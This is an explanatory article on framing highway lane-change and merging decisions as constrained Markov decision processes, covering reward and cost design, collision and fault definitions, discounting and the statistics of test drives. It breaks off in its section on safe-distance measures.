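# Highway driving decisions as a constrained Markov decision process: safety costs, reward design and cost limits

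## How a stretch of highway becomes a constrained Markov decision process

In an automated car, perception software estimates where the other vehicles are. A decision layer then chooses whether to keep the lane, change lanes, speed up or slow down, and control software works the steering and pedals. On a highway, the car makes these decisions about once a second, and each one changes the situation it faces at the next.

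Engineers have often written the decision-making layer as a set of rules. Many researchers now have a program learn it by trial and error in simulation, which requires an exact definition of good driving. Usually that definition is a single score, or reward, that gives points for speed and deducts them for a collision. In *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that including safety in the reward makes it hard to balance against the other objectives, so they separate the two using a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In a CMDP, the car maximizes its reward while keeping a separate safety cost, totalled over each drive and averaged over many drives, at or below a set limit.

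### A car closing on a slower one

An automated car, called the ego vehicle in this field, is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) in the right-hand lane of a two-lane carriageway. A car 60 metres ahead is travelling at 22 m/s. If neither changes speed, the ego vehicle will reach it in 7.5 seconds. The left lane is clear ahead, but a third car is coming up in it, 40 metres behind and travelling at 33 m/s. The ego vehicle has room to move over, but not for long, and the third driver may have to brake if it does.

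In a Markov decision process (MDP) for this situation, the state is the list of numbers that describes it at the moment of decision. Here, those numbers are the ego vehicle's speed and the position and speed of each of the other two cars. An action is one of the ego vehicle's options, such as keeping its lane, braking or moving left. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state for a given state and action. The next state is uncertain because, if the ego vehicle moves left, the third driver may brake, hold her speed or accelerate to close the gap.

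The ego vehicle receives a numerical reward at each decision. For simplicity, suppose the reward equals the vehicle's speed in m/s divided by 30. Driving at full speed then earns 1 per decision, and following the slower car at 22 m/s earns about 0.73.

A policy is a rule that assigns each state either an action or a probability for each possible action. Unlike a plan for one particular drive, it must cover every state that could come up, including states the car has never been in.

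The reward from a single decision is a poor guide to which policy is better, since braking now may slow the car but prevent a great deal of trouble later. An MDP therefore scores a policy by its total reward, with each later reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, which is below 1, once per decision step. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 counts for 0.95 at the next decision and about 0.60 ten decisions ahead. A car that held full speed for ever would collect 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, and a car that stayed behind the slower one would collect about 14.7. The total varies between drives because other drivers behave differently, so the aim is to maximise the average, called the expected total.

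### Adding a cost and a limit

On these numbers moving left looks plainly better, and the third driver does not come into it at all. A CMDP brings her in through a second score. Suppose that the cost is 1 at any decision step in which the ego vehicle forces another driver to brake hard, and 0 otherwise. Costs add up over the drive just as rewards do, and the engineer sets a limit, d, on their expected total. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Hybrid-Action Reinforcement Learning-Based Decision and Control for Discretionary Lane Change*, write a CMDP as a list of seven items, (S, A, R, P, γ, c, d). With r for the reward at a single decision, the problem is to find the policy π that will

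maximise R(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

subject to C(π) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ d.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S, with s₀, s₁, … | the set of possible states; the states at successive decisions | speeds and positions of the three cars |
| A, with a₀, a₁, … | the set of actions; the actions that the ego vehicle takes | keep lane, brake, move left |
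| P | probability of each next state for a given state and action | how likely the third driver is to brake |
| r(s, a) | reward for taking action a in state s | ego speed divided by 30 |
| c(s, a) | cost for taking action a in state s | 1 if another driver has to brake hard |
| γ | discount factor | 0.95 |
| d | cost limit | highest expected total cost that a policy may have |
| π | policy | the rule that picks the action |
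| E[ ] | average over chance events while the car follows π | average over many drives |
| R(π), C(π) | expected total reward and expected total cost of π | 20 for holding full speed; 0 for never forcing anybody to brake |

The inequality in the second line rules out any policy whose expected total cost is above d, however much reward it earns. Among the remaining policies only reward matters, so reducing the cost further below d gives a policy no advantage. The limit applies to the average across drives, so a single drive can exceed it. With d = 0.01, a policy may force somebody to brake hard in about one drive in a hundred, and the total cost of that drive is roughly a hundred times the limit.

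Authors differ over details. Li and colleagues use one discount factor for reward and cost, as above. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking*, give the cost a discount factor of its own, which allows an engineer to look further ahead for danger than for progress. (Discounting makes a collision far ahead count for less than a near one, which matters a good deal when the cost counts crashes.)

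The cost limit also means that the best policy may have to choose between actions at random, which an ordinary MDP never requires. Suppose that moving left brings an expected total reward of 20 and an expected total cost of 0.04, that staying behind brings 14.7 and 0, and that the limit d is 0.01. Always moving left would exceed the limit, and never moving left would give up reward that the limit allows. The best policy moves left with probability 0.25, which brings the expected cost to exactly 0.01 and the expected reward to about 16.

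*Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* considers problems with finitely many states and actions, K limits on long-run average costs and a condition on how the states connect. It proves that some optimal policy for such a problem randomises in at most K states, and a linear program can compute that policy. With a single safety limit, the policy randomises in at most one state. A fixed schedule is also optimal in that case, which in the example would mean moving left at every fourth such encounter. Both results follow from limiting the average cost.

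Constrained Markov decision processes were studied before they were applied to driving. In *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, Beutler and Ross (1985) studied a process that earns a reward and incurs a cost at every step, both depending on the state and the action. They maximised the time average of the reward under a hard limit on the time average of the cost. In the book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Altman (1999) considers a single controller with several objectives, such as delays, loss probabilities and throughputs. He optimises one and places inequality constraints on the others. The driving studies keep this structure but replace the long-run average with a discounted total, which better suits a simulated drive that ends after 20 seconds.

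Not all papers use the term CMDP for the same problem. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) cites Altman and calls its problem a CMDP, but applies the limits to individual decisions. In each state, the policy may choose only actions whose cost is at or below a threshold, where the cost is either the immediate one or the expected sum over the next few decisions. A policy that forced one hard brake in a hundred drives could meet the average limit above, but it would violate this per-decision limit when it forced the brake.

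### Learning a policy by trial and error

A linear program needs a manageable list of states and the exact transition probabilities. On a highway, dividing the distance to each neighbouring car into 20 steps and its speed into 10 gives 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, combinations for just four neighbours. Nobody can write down the exact transition probabilities either, since they depend on how likely a particular driver is to make room.

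Reinforcement learning needs neither. The program tries actions, records what follows and shifts the policy towards the actions that turned out well. Many methods use an action value, Q(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes Q-learning, the standard way to estimate this value. After each step, the program adds the reward just received to γ times the highest action value in the next state, then moves its old estimate part of the way towards that sum.

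Suppose the old estimate for moving left is 16, the car receives a reward of 1, and the best action value in the next state is 17. The new estimate is 1 + 0.95 × 17 = 17.15, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the old estimate from 16 to about 16.1. In a small problem, the values settle after enough updates, and the car can then drive by picking the action with the highest value.

A table can't hold values for 1.6 billion or more states, so researchers train a neural network to estimate them. Some train a second network that outputs the action probabilities directly. Li and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both do this with variants of soft actor-critic, an algorithm that gives the policy a bonus for keeping some randomness so that it keeps exploring. Li and colleagues also train a network to estimate future cost, using the same kind of recursion with c in place of r. The car then has estimates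 of future reward and future cost for every action, and several of these studies combine the two with a multiplier that the algorithm adjusts until the cost limit is met.

Training a policy takes a great deal of driving. Li and colleagues train for half a million steps, or about 69 hours of driving at two decisions per second. Kalweit and colleagues train from a stored batch of half a million transitions (a transition is one state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state), or about 278 hours at two seconds each. A policy that explores by acting more or less at random at first will also crash often. Most training therefore happens in simulators, and three of them recur.

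The first is highway-env, a light open-source simulator that reduces the road to vehicles moving on a plane; Li and colleagues built an on-ramp in it, and Liu and colleagues a four-lane highway. SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility) is an open-source traffic simulator whose built-in driver models move every vehicle that the researcher does not control, and both Kalweit and Xu, with their colleagues, use it. CARLA is a three-dimensional driving simulator with detailed vehicle dynamics and simulated sensors, in which Yan and colleagues train on two-lane and multi-lane roads and on ramps. (Their problem is an ordinary MDP. Safety enters it through the reward and through a check on each action, with no separate cost total.)

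The word "highway" covers quite different traffic in these studies. On Li and colleagues' ramp, all vehicles start at speeds between 17 and 27 m/s, and the ego vehicle has a 70-metre zone in which to merge. Xu and colleagues use a straight two-lane road one kilometre long, where the other vehicles never exceed 16.67 m/s (60 km/h). The car in the example, at 30 m/s, would be going nearly twice as fast as any other vehicle on that road.

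### What goes into the state

A neural network usually takes an input of fixed length, but the number of cars around the ego vehicle keeps changing, so most of the studies describe a fixed number of neighbours. Xu and colleagues use ten numbers: the distance and speed of the vehicles in front and behind in each of the two lanes, and the ego vehicle's speed and acceleration. In the example, two of those four neighbours would be missing, since there is no vehicle behind the ego vehicle in its own lane or ahead of it in the left lane.

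Li and colleagues describe each neighbouring vehicle by its distance from the ego vehicle along and across the road and by its relative speed in both directions. A car 60 metres ahead and 8 m/s slower presents much the same problem at kilometre 3 as at kilometre 300, and a network that received absolute positions would have to learn that.

The state still needs values for a missing vehicle. Liu and colleagues track the four nearest vehicles and fill in zeros for any that are missing. Taken literally, those zeros describe a car at the ego vehicle's position, moving at the same speed. Only the heading values show that the vehicle is missing, because the state records the cosine and sine of each heading, and no angle has both equal to zero. Li and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by including a separate entry for each vehicle that is 1 if the ego vehicle can observe it and 0 if not.

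Yan and colleagues take a third approach and fill in missing vehicles with virtual ones. If there is no vehicle in front, they add one at the far edge of the perception range, driving at the speed limit. If there is none behind, they add a stationary one equally far back. The network's input then always describes plausible traffic, and the virtual vehicles never pose a threat. Kalweit and colleagues replace the fixed places with a network architecture designed to accept a variable number of vehicles.

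The choice of neighbours in the list also matters. Xu and colleagues, and Yan and colleagues, include one vehicle in front and one behind in each of two lanes. Liu and colleagues select vehicles by distance, on a road with four lanes. In dense traffic the four nearest vehicles might all be slow, and the list would then leave out a fast car 70 metres back in the ego vehicle's target lane. The policy could not take that car into account, whatever the cost limit.

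A state may also need to include the ego vehicle's current manoeuvre and goals. Yan and colleagues start from 25 numbers, five for each of five vehicles, and add four more: the ego vehicle's current lane, whether it is near the line between the lanes, the lane it is heading for and its desired speed. A car astride the lane marking may be leaving the right lane or returning to it, and positions alone don't reliably show which.

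### What the car may do

In Kalweit and colleagues' setup, the policy chooses among three actions: keep the lane, change left or change right. SUMO's own controller handles acceleration and the distance to the car ahead. In the example, the ego vehicle could move out at once, or wait until the third car had passed and then follow it. It could not first speed up a little to widen the gap behind it, because the policy does not control speed.

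Li and colleagues use an action set of five commands: left, right, accelerate, decelerate and idle, where idling means holding the present speed. Yan and colleagues start from the same five. With these commands, the ego vehicle can speed up and then change lanes, or slow down and wait. It can issue only one command at each decision, so it has to adjust its speed before changing lanes.

Xu and colleagues remove that restriction. Their policy outputs both a yes-or-no choice about changing lane and an acceleration anywhere between −9.8 m/s² (about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road) and 5.0 m/s². They argue that one policy should choose both because a lane decision and the motion that carries it out depend so closely on each other. Liu and colleagues go further and let the policy set the acceleration and steering angle directly. Their policy has no separate lane-change action, so the car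 changes lane only when the steering angles add up to a lane change.

A short list of commands is practical because a program can compute the value of each one and choose the command with the highest value. It can also check each command and rule out any that look dangerous. Continuous actions can't be listed this way, so a separate policy network has to produce the action.

The choice of actions also determines which costs the policy can reduce. In the SUMO study by Kalweit and colleagues, the built-in controller keeps the distance to the car ahead, so they treat driving straight on as always safe, and the safety rule applies only to lane changes. If an engineer added a cost for getting close to a slower car ahead in that set-up, the policy could reduce it only by changing lane.

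### How often the car decides, and what carries the decision out

| Study | Commands | Time between decisions | Distance covered at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalweit and colleagues | three lane commands | 2 s | 60 m |
| Xu and colleagues | lane choice with acceleration | 1 s for the lane choice | 30 m |
| Li and colleagues | five speed and lane commands | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Liu and colleagues | acceleration and steering | 0.1 s | 3 m |

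The interval between decisions varies by a factor of 20. At one decision every two seconds, the ego vehicle in the example would close the gap to the slower car in fewer than four decisions. If the slower car braked at 8 m/s² just after a decision, it would slow by 16 m/s before the next one. A policy this slow can be reasonable only because a faster system controls the following distance in the meantime.

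Li and colleagues use a model predictive controller to carry out the policy's commands. The policy issues a command twice a second, while the simulation runs at ten steps per second. "Accelerate" becomes a target speed one fixed increment above the present speed, and "left" becomes a target path along the centre line of the left lane. The controller then uses a simple model of the car's motion to predict the next ten time steps, and chooses the accelerations and steering angles that keep the car closest to the target without large control movements. It must keep acceleration within half of gravitational acceleration and the steering angle within π/8 radians (22.5 degrees). It applies the first step of its solution, observes the car's new position and solves the problem again.

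In CARLA, Yan and colleagues leave this job to the simulator's default vehicle control. Xu and colleagues have no such layer and ignore vehicle dynamics and delays, so a lane change takes effect as soon as the policy selects it. A real car takes several seconds to change lanes and is exposed to traffic in both lanes while it does so. Their ego vehicle skips that phase, so the cost leaves out some of the danger it should include.

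The low-level controller is part of the policy's transition function P, because the same command in the same state leads to a different next state under a different controller. A policy trained with one controller has therefore met its cost limit only for that controller. Replacing the controller changes P and therefore, strictly speaking, the problem.

The decision interval also affects the two totals. The discount factor applies once per decision, not once per second. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten seconds ahead keeps 95 per cent of its value if the car decides every two seconds, 82 per cent at two decisions per second and 37 per cent at ten. A dangerous situation that lasts three seconds and has a cost of 1 at every decision adds about 6 to the total cost at two decisions per second and about 30 at ten, before discounting. The same d may therefore set quite different standards of driving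 in two studies.

### The Markov assumption and other drivers' intentions

Under the Markov assumption, as Yan and colleagues write it, the probability of the next state given the present state and action does not change when all earlier states and actions are also considered. The present state must therefore contain everything from the past that helps predict the future. A photograph of the road would not be enough, because it shows where the cars are but not how fast they are going, and a second photograph taken a moment earlier would improve a forecast of the next state. If the state includes speeds, the earlier photograph adds much less to the forecast.

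It still adds something, because drivers differ in ways that position and speed do not reveal. The driver of the third car, 40 metres back in the left lane at 33 m/s, may be happy to let others in, or she may close the gap as soon as she sees an indicator. The state is the same in both cases. If one driver in five would close the gap, the state alone gives a probability of 0.2 that it will close.

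Now suppose that drivers of the second kind speed up 70 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent, and that an observer has seen the car speed up over the last few seconds. By Bayes' rule, the probability that its driver is of the second kind rises from 0.2 to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.08), or about 0.64. The car's earlier motion has changed the forecast, so the state was not a full description and the Markov assumption fails.

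Simulated traffic can have this property too. In the overtaking study by Liu and colleagues, two well-known driver models control the other vehicles. The Intelligent Driver Model sets a car's acceleration from its own speed, its gap to the car ahead and the closing speed. A second model, MOBIL, decides on lane changes by weighing the driver's own gain against the inconvenience to others. At the start of each episode (one simulated drive), the program randomly draws new parameters for these models, including each driver's target speed, preferred time gap and politeness. Liu and colleagues correctly describe the vehicles' motion as fully observable, but the state does not include the drivers' politeness.

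Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, because the car's observations reveal only part of the true state. As one remedy, Liu and colleagues train a model that combines each new observation with a running summary of the earlier ones. In principle, this summary can capture that a particular driver tends to close gaps. A policy that receives only the current positions and speeds can't detect this, so it must treat every driver as the average driver in that state.

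In that case, the cost limit has a narrower meaning, because the expected total cost is an average over the simulator's mix of drivers. If one simulated driver in five closes gaps, a policy may meet its limit in simulation but exceed it on a road where two in five do. Recordings of real traffic help somewhat. Besides using SUMO, Kalweit and colleagues train on the highD data set, 147 hours of German highway traffic filmed from above, from which they extract about 20,000 transitions with some 5,000 lane changes. The drivers in these recordings are real people with their own intentions, though the recordings show only their actions.

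Exact measurement is a separate assumption, which the simulator studies mostly make with little comment. Xu and colleagues assume that the ego vehicle accurately perceives every vehicle within 200 metres. Yan and colleagues state that they read positions and speeds directly from the simulator as ground truth; their car's only sensor detects collisions. A real car has to estimate positions and speeds from cameras, radar or lidar. In the example, an error of up to 2 m/s either way in the slower car's speed could put the estimated time until contact anywhere from 6 to 10 seconds, instead of 7.5. An expected cost measured with exact positions and speeds leaves out whatever such errors would add on a real road.

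## Costs that count collisions

The simplest safety cost is 1 at any decision step in which the ego vehicle collides and 0 otherwise. *ActSafe* (2024), a paper on safe exploration in reinforcement learning, gives a cost of 1 per collision as its example of what a CMDP might limit. *CRLLK* (Gao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses the same cost to train small robot cars to keep their lane. The engineer has no weights to choose, but the meaning of a limit on collisions depends on when a drive ends, on the discount factor and on which events count as collisions.

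### When the expected cost is a probability

In the merging study by Li and colleagues, a simulated drive ends when the ego vehicle reaches its goal or collides. Each drive can contain at most one collision, so its total collision cost is 0 or 1. If a collision happens with probability p, the expected total without discounting is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. A limit of d = 0.01 therefore allows the car to crash in at most one drive in a hundred on average.

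The limit is set per drive, so how strict it is depends on how long a drive lasts. Each merge takes about 12 seconds, so one crash per hundred merges is about one every 20 minutes of merging. If each merge took 24 seconds, the same limit would allow only one crash every 40 minutes.

Some simulators let the drive continue after a collision. The total cost then counts every step the car spends in contact, so a long scrape along a barrier adds far more to it than a single knock. Every drive with a collision has a total cost of at least 1, so the expected total is at least the probability of a collision. A limit on the expected total is therefore stricter than the same limit on the probability of a collision, by an amount that depends on how long the contacts last.

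### A crash ten seconds away

At two decisions per second, a collision ten seconds ahead is 20 decisions away. A discount factor of 0.99 weights it by 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, and a discount factor of 0.9 weights it by about 0.12. The table shows how this discounting affects a limit of d = 0.01 if all of a policy's collisions happen at the same point in the drive.

| Time of collision | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Crash rate allowed | Weight at γ = 0.9 | Crash rate allowed |
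|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.96 | 1.0% | 0.66 | 1.5% |
| 5 s | 0.90 | 1.1% | 0.35 | 2.9% |
| 10 s | 0.82 | 1.2% | 0.12 | 8.2% |
| 20 s | 0.67 | 1.5% | 0.015 | 68% |

With γ = 0.9, a policy could crash in two drives out of three and stay within the limit if every crash happened 20 seconds into the drive. No real policy would crash at such a regular time, but a policy can still lower its expected cost by postponing collisions without preventing any. A manoeuvre that replaces a small risk now with a larger one later may therefore look like an improvement.

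The discounted expected cost is also a probability. If the drive stopped with probability 1 − γ after each decision, regardless of traffic, this cost would be the probability that the car crashes before the drive stops. On average, such a drive would last ten decisions, or five seconds, when γ = 0.9, and 50 seconds when γ = 0.99.

A five-second horizon may be enough for the reward, since the car is rewarded for speed at every step and the benefit of a faster lane soon appears. It is too short for a crash that became likely ten seconds earlier. A single discount factor imposes the same horizon on both, which is a good reason to give the cost its own factor, γ_c. In their 2026 overtaking study, Liu and colleagues say theirs reflects how safety risks accumulate over time. Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, also use a separate factor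 for highway driving, as does *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026). *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes γ_c in the definition of a constraint, along with the cost and the threshold. That seems right, because the strictness of a threshold such as d = 0.01 depends on γ_c.

Setting γ_c to 1 would restore the probability of a crash, and the total would stay finite because a drive ends at its first collision. But learning would be harder, because each update builds on the estimate for the next step, and errors in that estimate would pass back at full size instead of being shrunk by a discount factor below 1.

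Gao and colleagues compromise by setting their limit on the undiscounted number of collisions but updating the policy with the discounted cost, which suits the step-by-step recursion. Their limit was 0.02 collisions per episode. In tests over 100 episodes, the policies trained under this constraint averaged 0.17 collisions per episode with discrete actions and 0.05 with continuous ones, compared with 0.38 and 0.34 for policies trained on a fixed reward. The constraint reduced collisions considerably, but neither constrained policy met the limit. The mismatch between the discounted and undiscounted totals may be part of the reason, though the experiment didn't isolate its effect from other causes.

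*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) recommends a single discount factor for all signals. It adds an undiscounted running total of the cost to the state, starting at minus the budget, so that the policy can account for the remaining budget. This is useful when cost builds up in small amounts. If the cost counts collisions and the drive ends at the first one, the total stays at its starting value until the crash and gives the policy no information before then.

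### Light touches and high-speed crashes

In the opening example, the ego vehicle closes on the slower car at 8 m/s. If it brakes late and touches the other car's bumper at 0.5 m/s, the cost is 1. If it doesn't brake at all, the cost is also 1, although the cars must absorb 256 times as much energy, because the energy grows with the square of the closing speed. With no discounting and d = 0.01, a policy that gently bumps another car in two drives out of a hundred breaks the limit, while one that hits another car at full closing speed in one drive out of a hundred meets it.

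Official crash definitions are more detailed. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) sorts police-reported crashes into three classes: fatal crashes, in which somebody dies within 30 days; injury crashes; and crashes with property damage only. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. Its order defines a crash as an impact that results, or allegedly results, in property damage, injury or death, so a touch that leaves no mark would not qualify. A May 2026 NHTSA notice requires a report of any such crash that sends somebody to hospital.

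An engineer can make the cost reflect severity by replacing the 1 for each collision with a number that grows with the harm. The expected total then measures expected harm, but somebody has to decide how much a minor collision counts relative to a serious one. If a bump has a cost of 0.01 and a serious crash has a cost of 1, the cost limit allows a hundred bumps in place of one serious crash.

The weights in highway studies are rather crude. *Towards Robust Decision-Making for Autonomous Highway Driving Based on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a collision and an illegal lane change the same large cost, and gives leaving the road a larger one on the grounds that it exposes the occupants to unpredictable dangers. Liu and colleagues set the cost of a collision or a lane violation at 5.0 and add a continuous measure of risk from nearby traffic and road edges.

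Such a sum is a poor measure of crashes. In light traffic, Liu and colleagues' policy had no collisions and still averaged a cost of 8.2 per drive. In dense traffic, about 8 per cent of drives ended in a collision. Each collision adds 5.0, so collisions contributed only roughly 0.4 to the average cost of 17.8. A policy could have twice as many collisions at the same total cost if it kept slightly further from the road edge.

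Other schemes weight a collision by what the car hits or by the harm it does. The nuPlan benchmark for driving software, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), multiplies a planner's score by 0 if it is at fault in a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, and by 0.5 if it hits a single object, regardless of speed. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) estimates the harm to everyone on the road and compares the result with a "selfish" mode. One term in its cost takes the worst possible harm to anyone, however unlikely, and raises it to a power of at least 1. If harm runs from 0 to 1, a power of 2 turns a harm of 0.1 into 0.01 and a harm of 0.9 into 0.81, so severe cases dominate. Because this term leaves out likelihood, it could be as high for passing a motorcyclist with plenty of room as for passing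 one with little.

### Whose collision it is

If the ego vehicle is stopped in a queue and another car hits it from behind, a cost function that counts all contacts assigns a cost of 1, even though the ego vehicle probably could not have avoided the collision. Several research groups therefore count only collisions for which the ego vehicle is at fault, but they define fault differently.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), which follows nuPlan, assigns fault by the angle of contact. The ego vehicle is at fault if it drives into something ahead of it or into a stationary vehicle, and not at fault if it is standing still. For contact from the side or from behind, it is at fault only if it was changing lane, meaning it overlapped at least two lanes and was drifting sideways. Contact with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user is always its fault. In *From Prediction to Planning With Goal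 Conditioned Lane Graph Traversals* (2023), the ego vehicle is at fault if it hits something stationary or if the contact is at its front or sides. In *REFINE* (2022), it is at fault for any contact that occurs while it is moving.

| What happens | Any contact | Angle and lane change | Front or side contact | Contact while moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle stands in a queue; a car runs into its back | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
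| Ego vehicle holds its lane and speed; a car runs into its back | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ego vehicle holds its lane; a neighbour drifts into its side | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ego vehicle cuts in; the car behind hits it during the lane change | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ego vehicle brakes to a standstill for no reason; the car behind hits it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ego vehicle cuts in; two other cars collide with each other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

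All three fault rules give a cost of 0 for braking to a stop in front of another vehicle, so training on them doesn't discourage a policy from braking when someone is close behind. *REFINE* mentions a stricter variant, under which the ego vehicle must also leave the surrounding vehicles enough time to stop safely. Fault for a cut-in also depends on timing. Under the angle rule, once the ego vehicle no longer overlaps two lanes, an impact from behind counts as the other driver's fault, even if it happens only a moment later.

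Leaving out collisions that aren't the ego vehicle's fault suits a test that replays recorded traffic, where the cars behind can't react to the ego vehicle and may drive straight through it. It is less suitable for a limit meant to protect people, because injuries are just as severe when someone else is at fault, and good drivers avoid many collisions that others would have caused.

Counting every collision can also make a cost limit impossible to meet. For example, if other drivers hit the ego vehicle in 0.5 per cent of drives whatever it does, no policy can meet a limit of 0.4 per cent.

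In the last row of the table, which is the hardest case, the ego vehicle moves left, the third driver brakes, and the car behind hits hers. None of the four costs counts this collision, because the ego vehicle touches no other vehicle. NHTSA's definition would count the ego vehicle as involved, because it includes any vehicle that contributes, or allegedly contributes, to a crash by steering, braking or accelerating.

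The ego vehicle's contribution to a crash is hard to turn into a formula. One could rerun the simulation without the lane change, using the same random draws, and assign the ego vehicle a cost if the crash no longer happens. But almost any change to a drive alters what follows, and this test would also count crashes in which the ego vehicle's only role was being there. A cost for forcing another driver to brake hard, as in the opening example, doesn't require measuring contribution, because it applies to the cut-in whether or not a crash follows.

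### Too few crashes to learn from

A collision cost becomes less informative as the policy improves. In Li and colleagues' study, a 12-second merge takes 24 decisions. If the policy crashed in 0.5 per cent of merges and collisions were the only cost, only about one decision in 4,800 would have a nonzero cost. Their algorithm learns from a store of the latest 100,000 decisions, which would contain about 21 collisions. It draws batches of 256 decisions from this store, and about 95 per cent of them would contain no collision.

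When collisions are rare, a network that predicted zero cost everywhere would be almost right, so training would do little to correct it. Even when a collision does occur, the cost falls on the final step, but the mistake may have been a lane change several seconds earlier. Training has to propagate that cost back through every decision in between, even though most drives that passed through similar states ended safely.

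It is just as hard to tell during training whether the policy meets its limit. With a true crash rate of 0.5 per cent, a sample of 20 drives contains no collision about 90 per cent of the time, so the policy appears never to crash. In the remaining samples, the measured rate is at least 5 per cent, ten times the true one. An algorithm that uses such samples to adjust the weight it gives to cost will keep relying on wrong estimates. Li and colleagues, like most of these researchers, add costs for dangerous situations without a collision, partly because those occur often enough to learn from.

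### What 400 test drives can establish

The scarcity of collisions also affects testing. Li and colleagues tested each trained policy on 400 drives at each traffic density. In dense traffic, they report collision rates of 0.003 (about one collision) for their full method and 0.010 (about four) for the same basic algorithm without constraints. The constrained method therefore appears three or four times safer.

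A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For no collisions in n drives, the upper end is the rate p at which a clean test would have only a 5 per cent chance, so that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. With n = 400, p is about 0.75 per cent. (A quick approximation is 3/n.)

| Collisions in 400 drives | Observed rate | True rates compatible with it |
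|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | up to 0.75% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.01% to 1.4% |
| 4 | 1% | 0.3% to 2.5% |

The intervals for one and four collisions overlap from 0.3 to 1.4 per cent. Overlap alone does not rule out a real difference, but a direct calculation also gives little evidence of one. If both policies were equally safe, each of the five collisions would be equally likely to occur under either policy, and a split of four to one or wider would come up 12 times in 32. The researchers would need about 1,700 drives with each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between collision rates of 0.25 and 1 per cent.

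The same reasoning applies to a report of no collisions. A policy that crashed in 2 per cent of drives would have only a 0.03 per cent chance of completing 400 drives without a collision, so the test does rule out a policy that bad, but a policy with a true rate of 0.25 per cent would pass more than a third of the time. Four hundred merges also amount to only 80 minutes of driving, so the upper bound of 0.75 per cent corresponds to a crash every 27 minutes, which would be unacceptable in a human driver. Even showing that a policy meets a limit of 0.5 per cent takes about 600 drives without a collision.

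Liu and colleagues ran 100 trials at each density. Their policy had no collisions in light traffic, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3 per cent. Samples of this size can still show larger differences. In dense traffic, the learned policy crashed in about 8 drives out of 100 and the rule-based comparison controller in none. Chance would produce a gap that wide less than once in a hundred times.

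These bounds assume that the test drives are independent and that nobody used them to choose the best version of the policy. They also hold only for the traffic in the simulator. The rule-based controller in Liu and colleagues' test follows the same two driver models as the cars around it, so it never encounters a driver who behaves in a way those models don't allow. *Towards Robust Decision-Making for Autonomous Highway Driving Based on Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a "zero-collision rate" in CARLA, but the other cars there change lanes at random only when it is safe, so no number of these drives would test how the policy responds when another car cuts in dangerously.

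## Costs that count lost safety margin

An automated car can drive five metres behind another car for an hour without hitting it and have a collision cost of zero. To penalise such driving, designers add a cost when the safety margin gets small. The safety margin is the distance or time left before a collision becomes hard or impossible to avoid.

A policy loses safety margin far more often than it crashes. In the merging example above, only one decision in 4,800 had a nonzero collision cost. If the policy had too little margin at 2 per cent of its decisions, a training batch of 256 decisions would contain about five with a nonzero margin cost. A margin cost also comes sooner after the decision that caused it than a collision cost does. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, name sparse cost signals as the main reason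 CMDP methods often fail to eliminate violations.

Traffic engineers counted near misses decades before anyone trained a driving policy. *AgenticConflictLens* (2026), a paper on finding conflicts in long traffic videos, cites John Hayward's 1972 paper on identifying near misses with a "scale of danger" and a 1989 US Federal Highway Administration manual for roadside observers.

### Time to collision and time headway

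Two of the most common measures divide the gap to the car ahead by a speed:

time to collision = gap / (ego speed − speed of the car ahead)

time headway = gap / ego speed

If the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, 30 metres behind a car travelling at 25 m/s, the time to collision is 30/5 = 6 seconds and the headway is 30/30 = 1 second. With a cutoff of 2 seconds for both measures, this state is safe by time to collision but unsafe by headway.

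Time to collision and headway can disagree because time to collision assumes that both cars hold their present speeds. If two cars travel at 30 m/s with a gap of 10 metres, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite. But if the front car brakes at 6 m/s² and the ego vehicle brakes equally hard one second later, they collide about 2.2 seconds after the front car starts braking, at a closing speed of 6 m/s. The headway of a third of a second gives some warning of this.

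Headway ignores the speed of the car ahead. At 30 m/s, a gap of 60 metres is a headway of 2 seconds whether the other car is also doing 30 m/s or standing still with a flat tyre. In the second case, the ego vehicle has 2 seconds until impact. (As long as the car ahead isn't reversing, headway is never longer than time to collision, and the two are equal when that car is stationary.)

### Safe distance

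A third measure covers both dangers by asking how much room the ego vehicle would need if the car ahead braked as hard as it could. With v for the ego vehicle's speed, u for the other car's speed, ρ for the ego vehicle's reaction time, and b and B for the braking of the ego vehicle and the other car, the usual formula is

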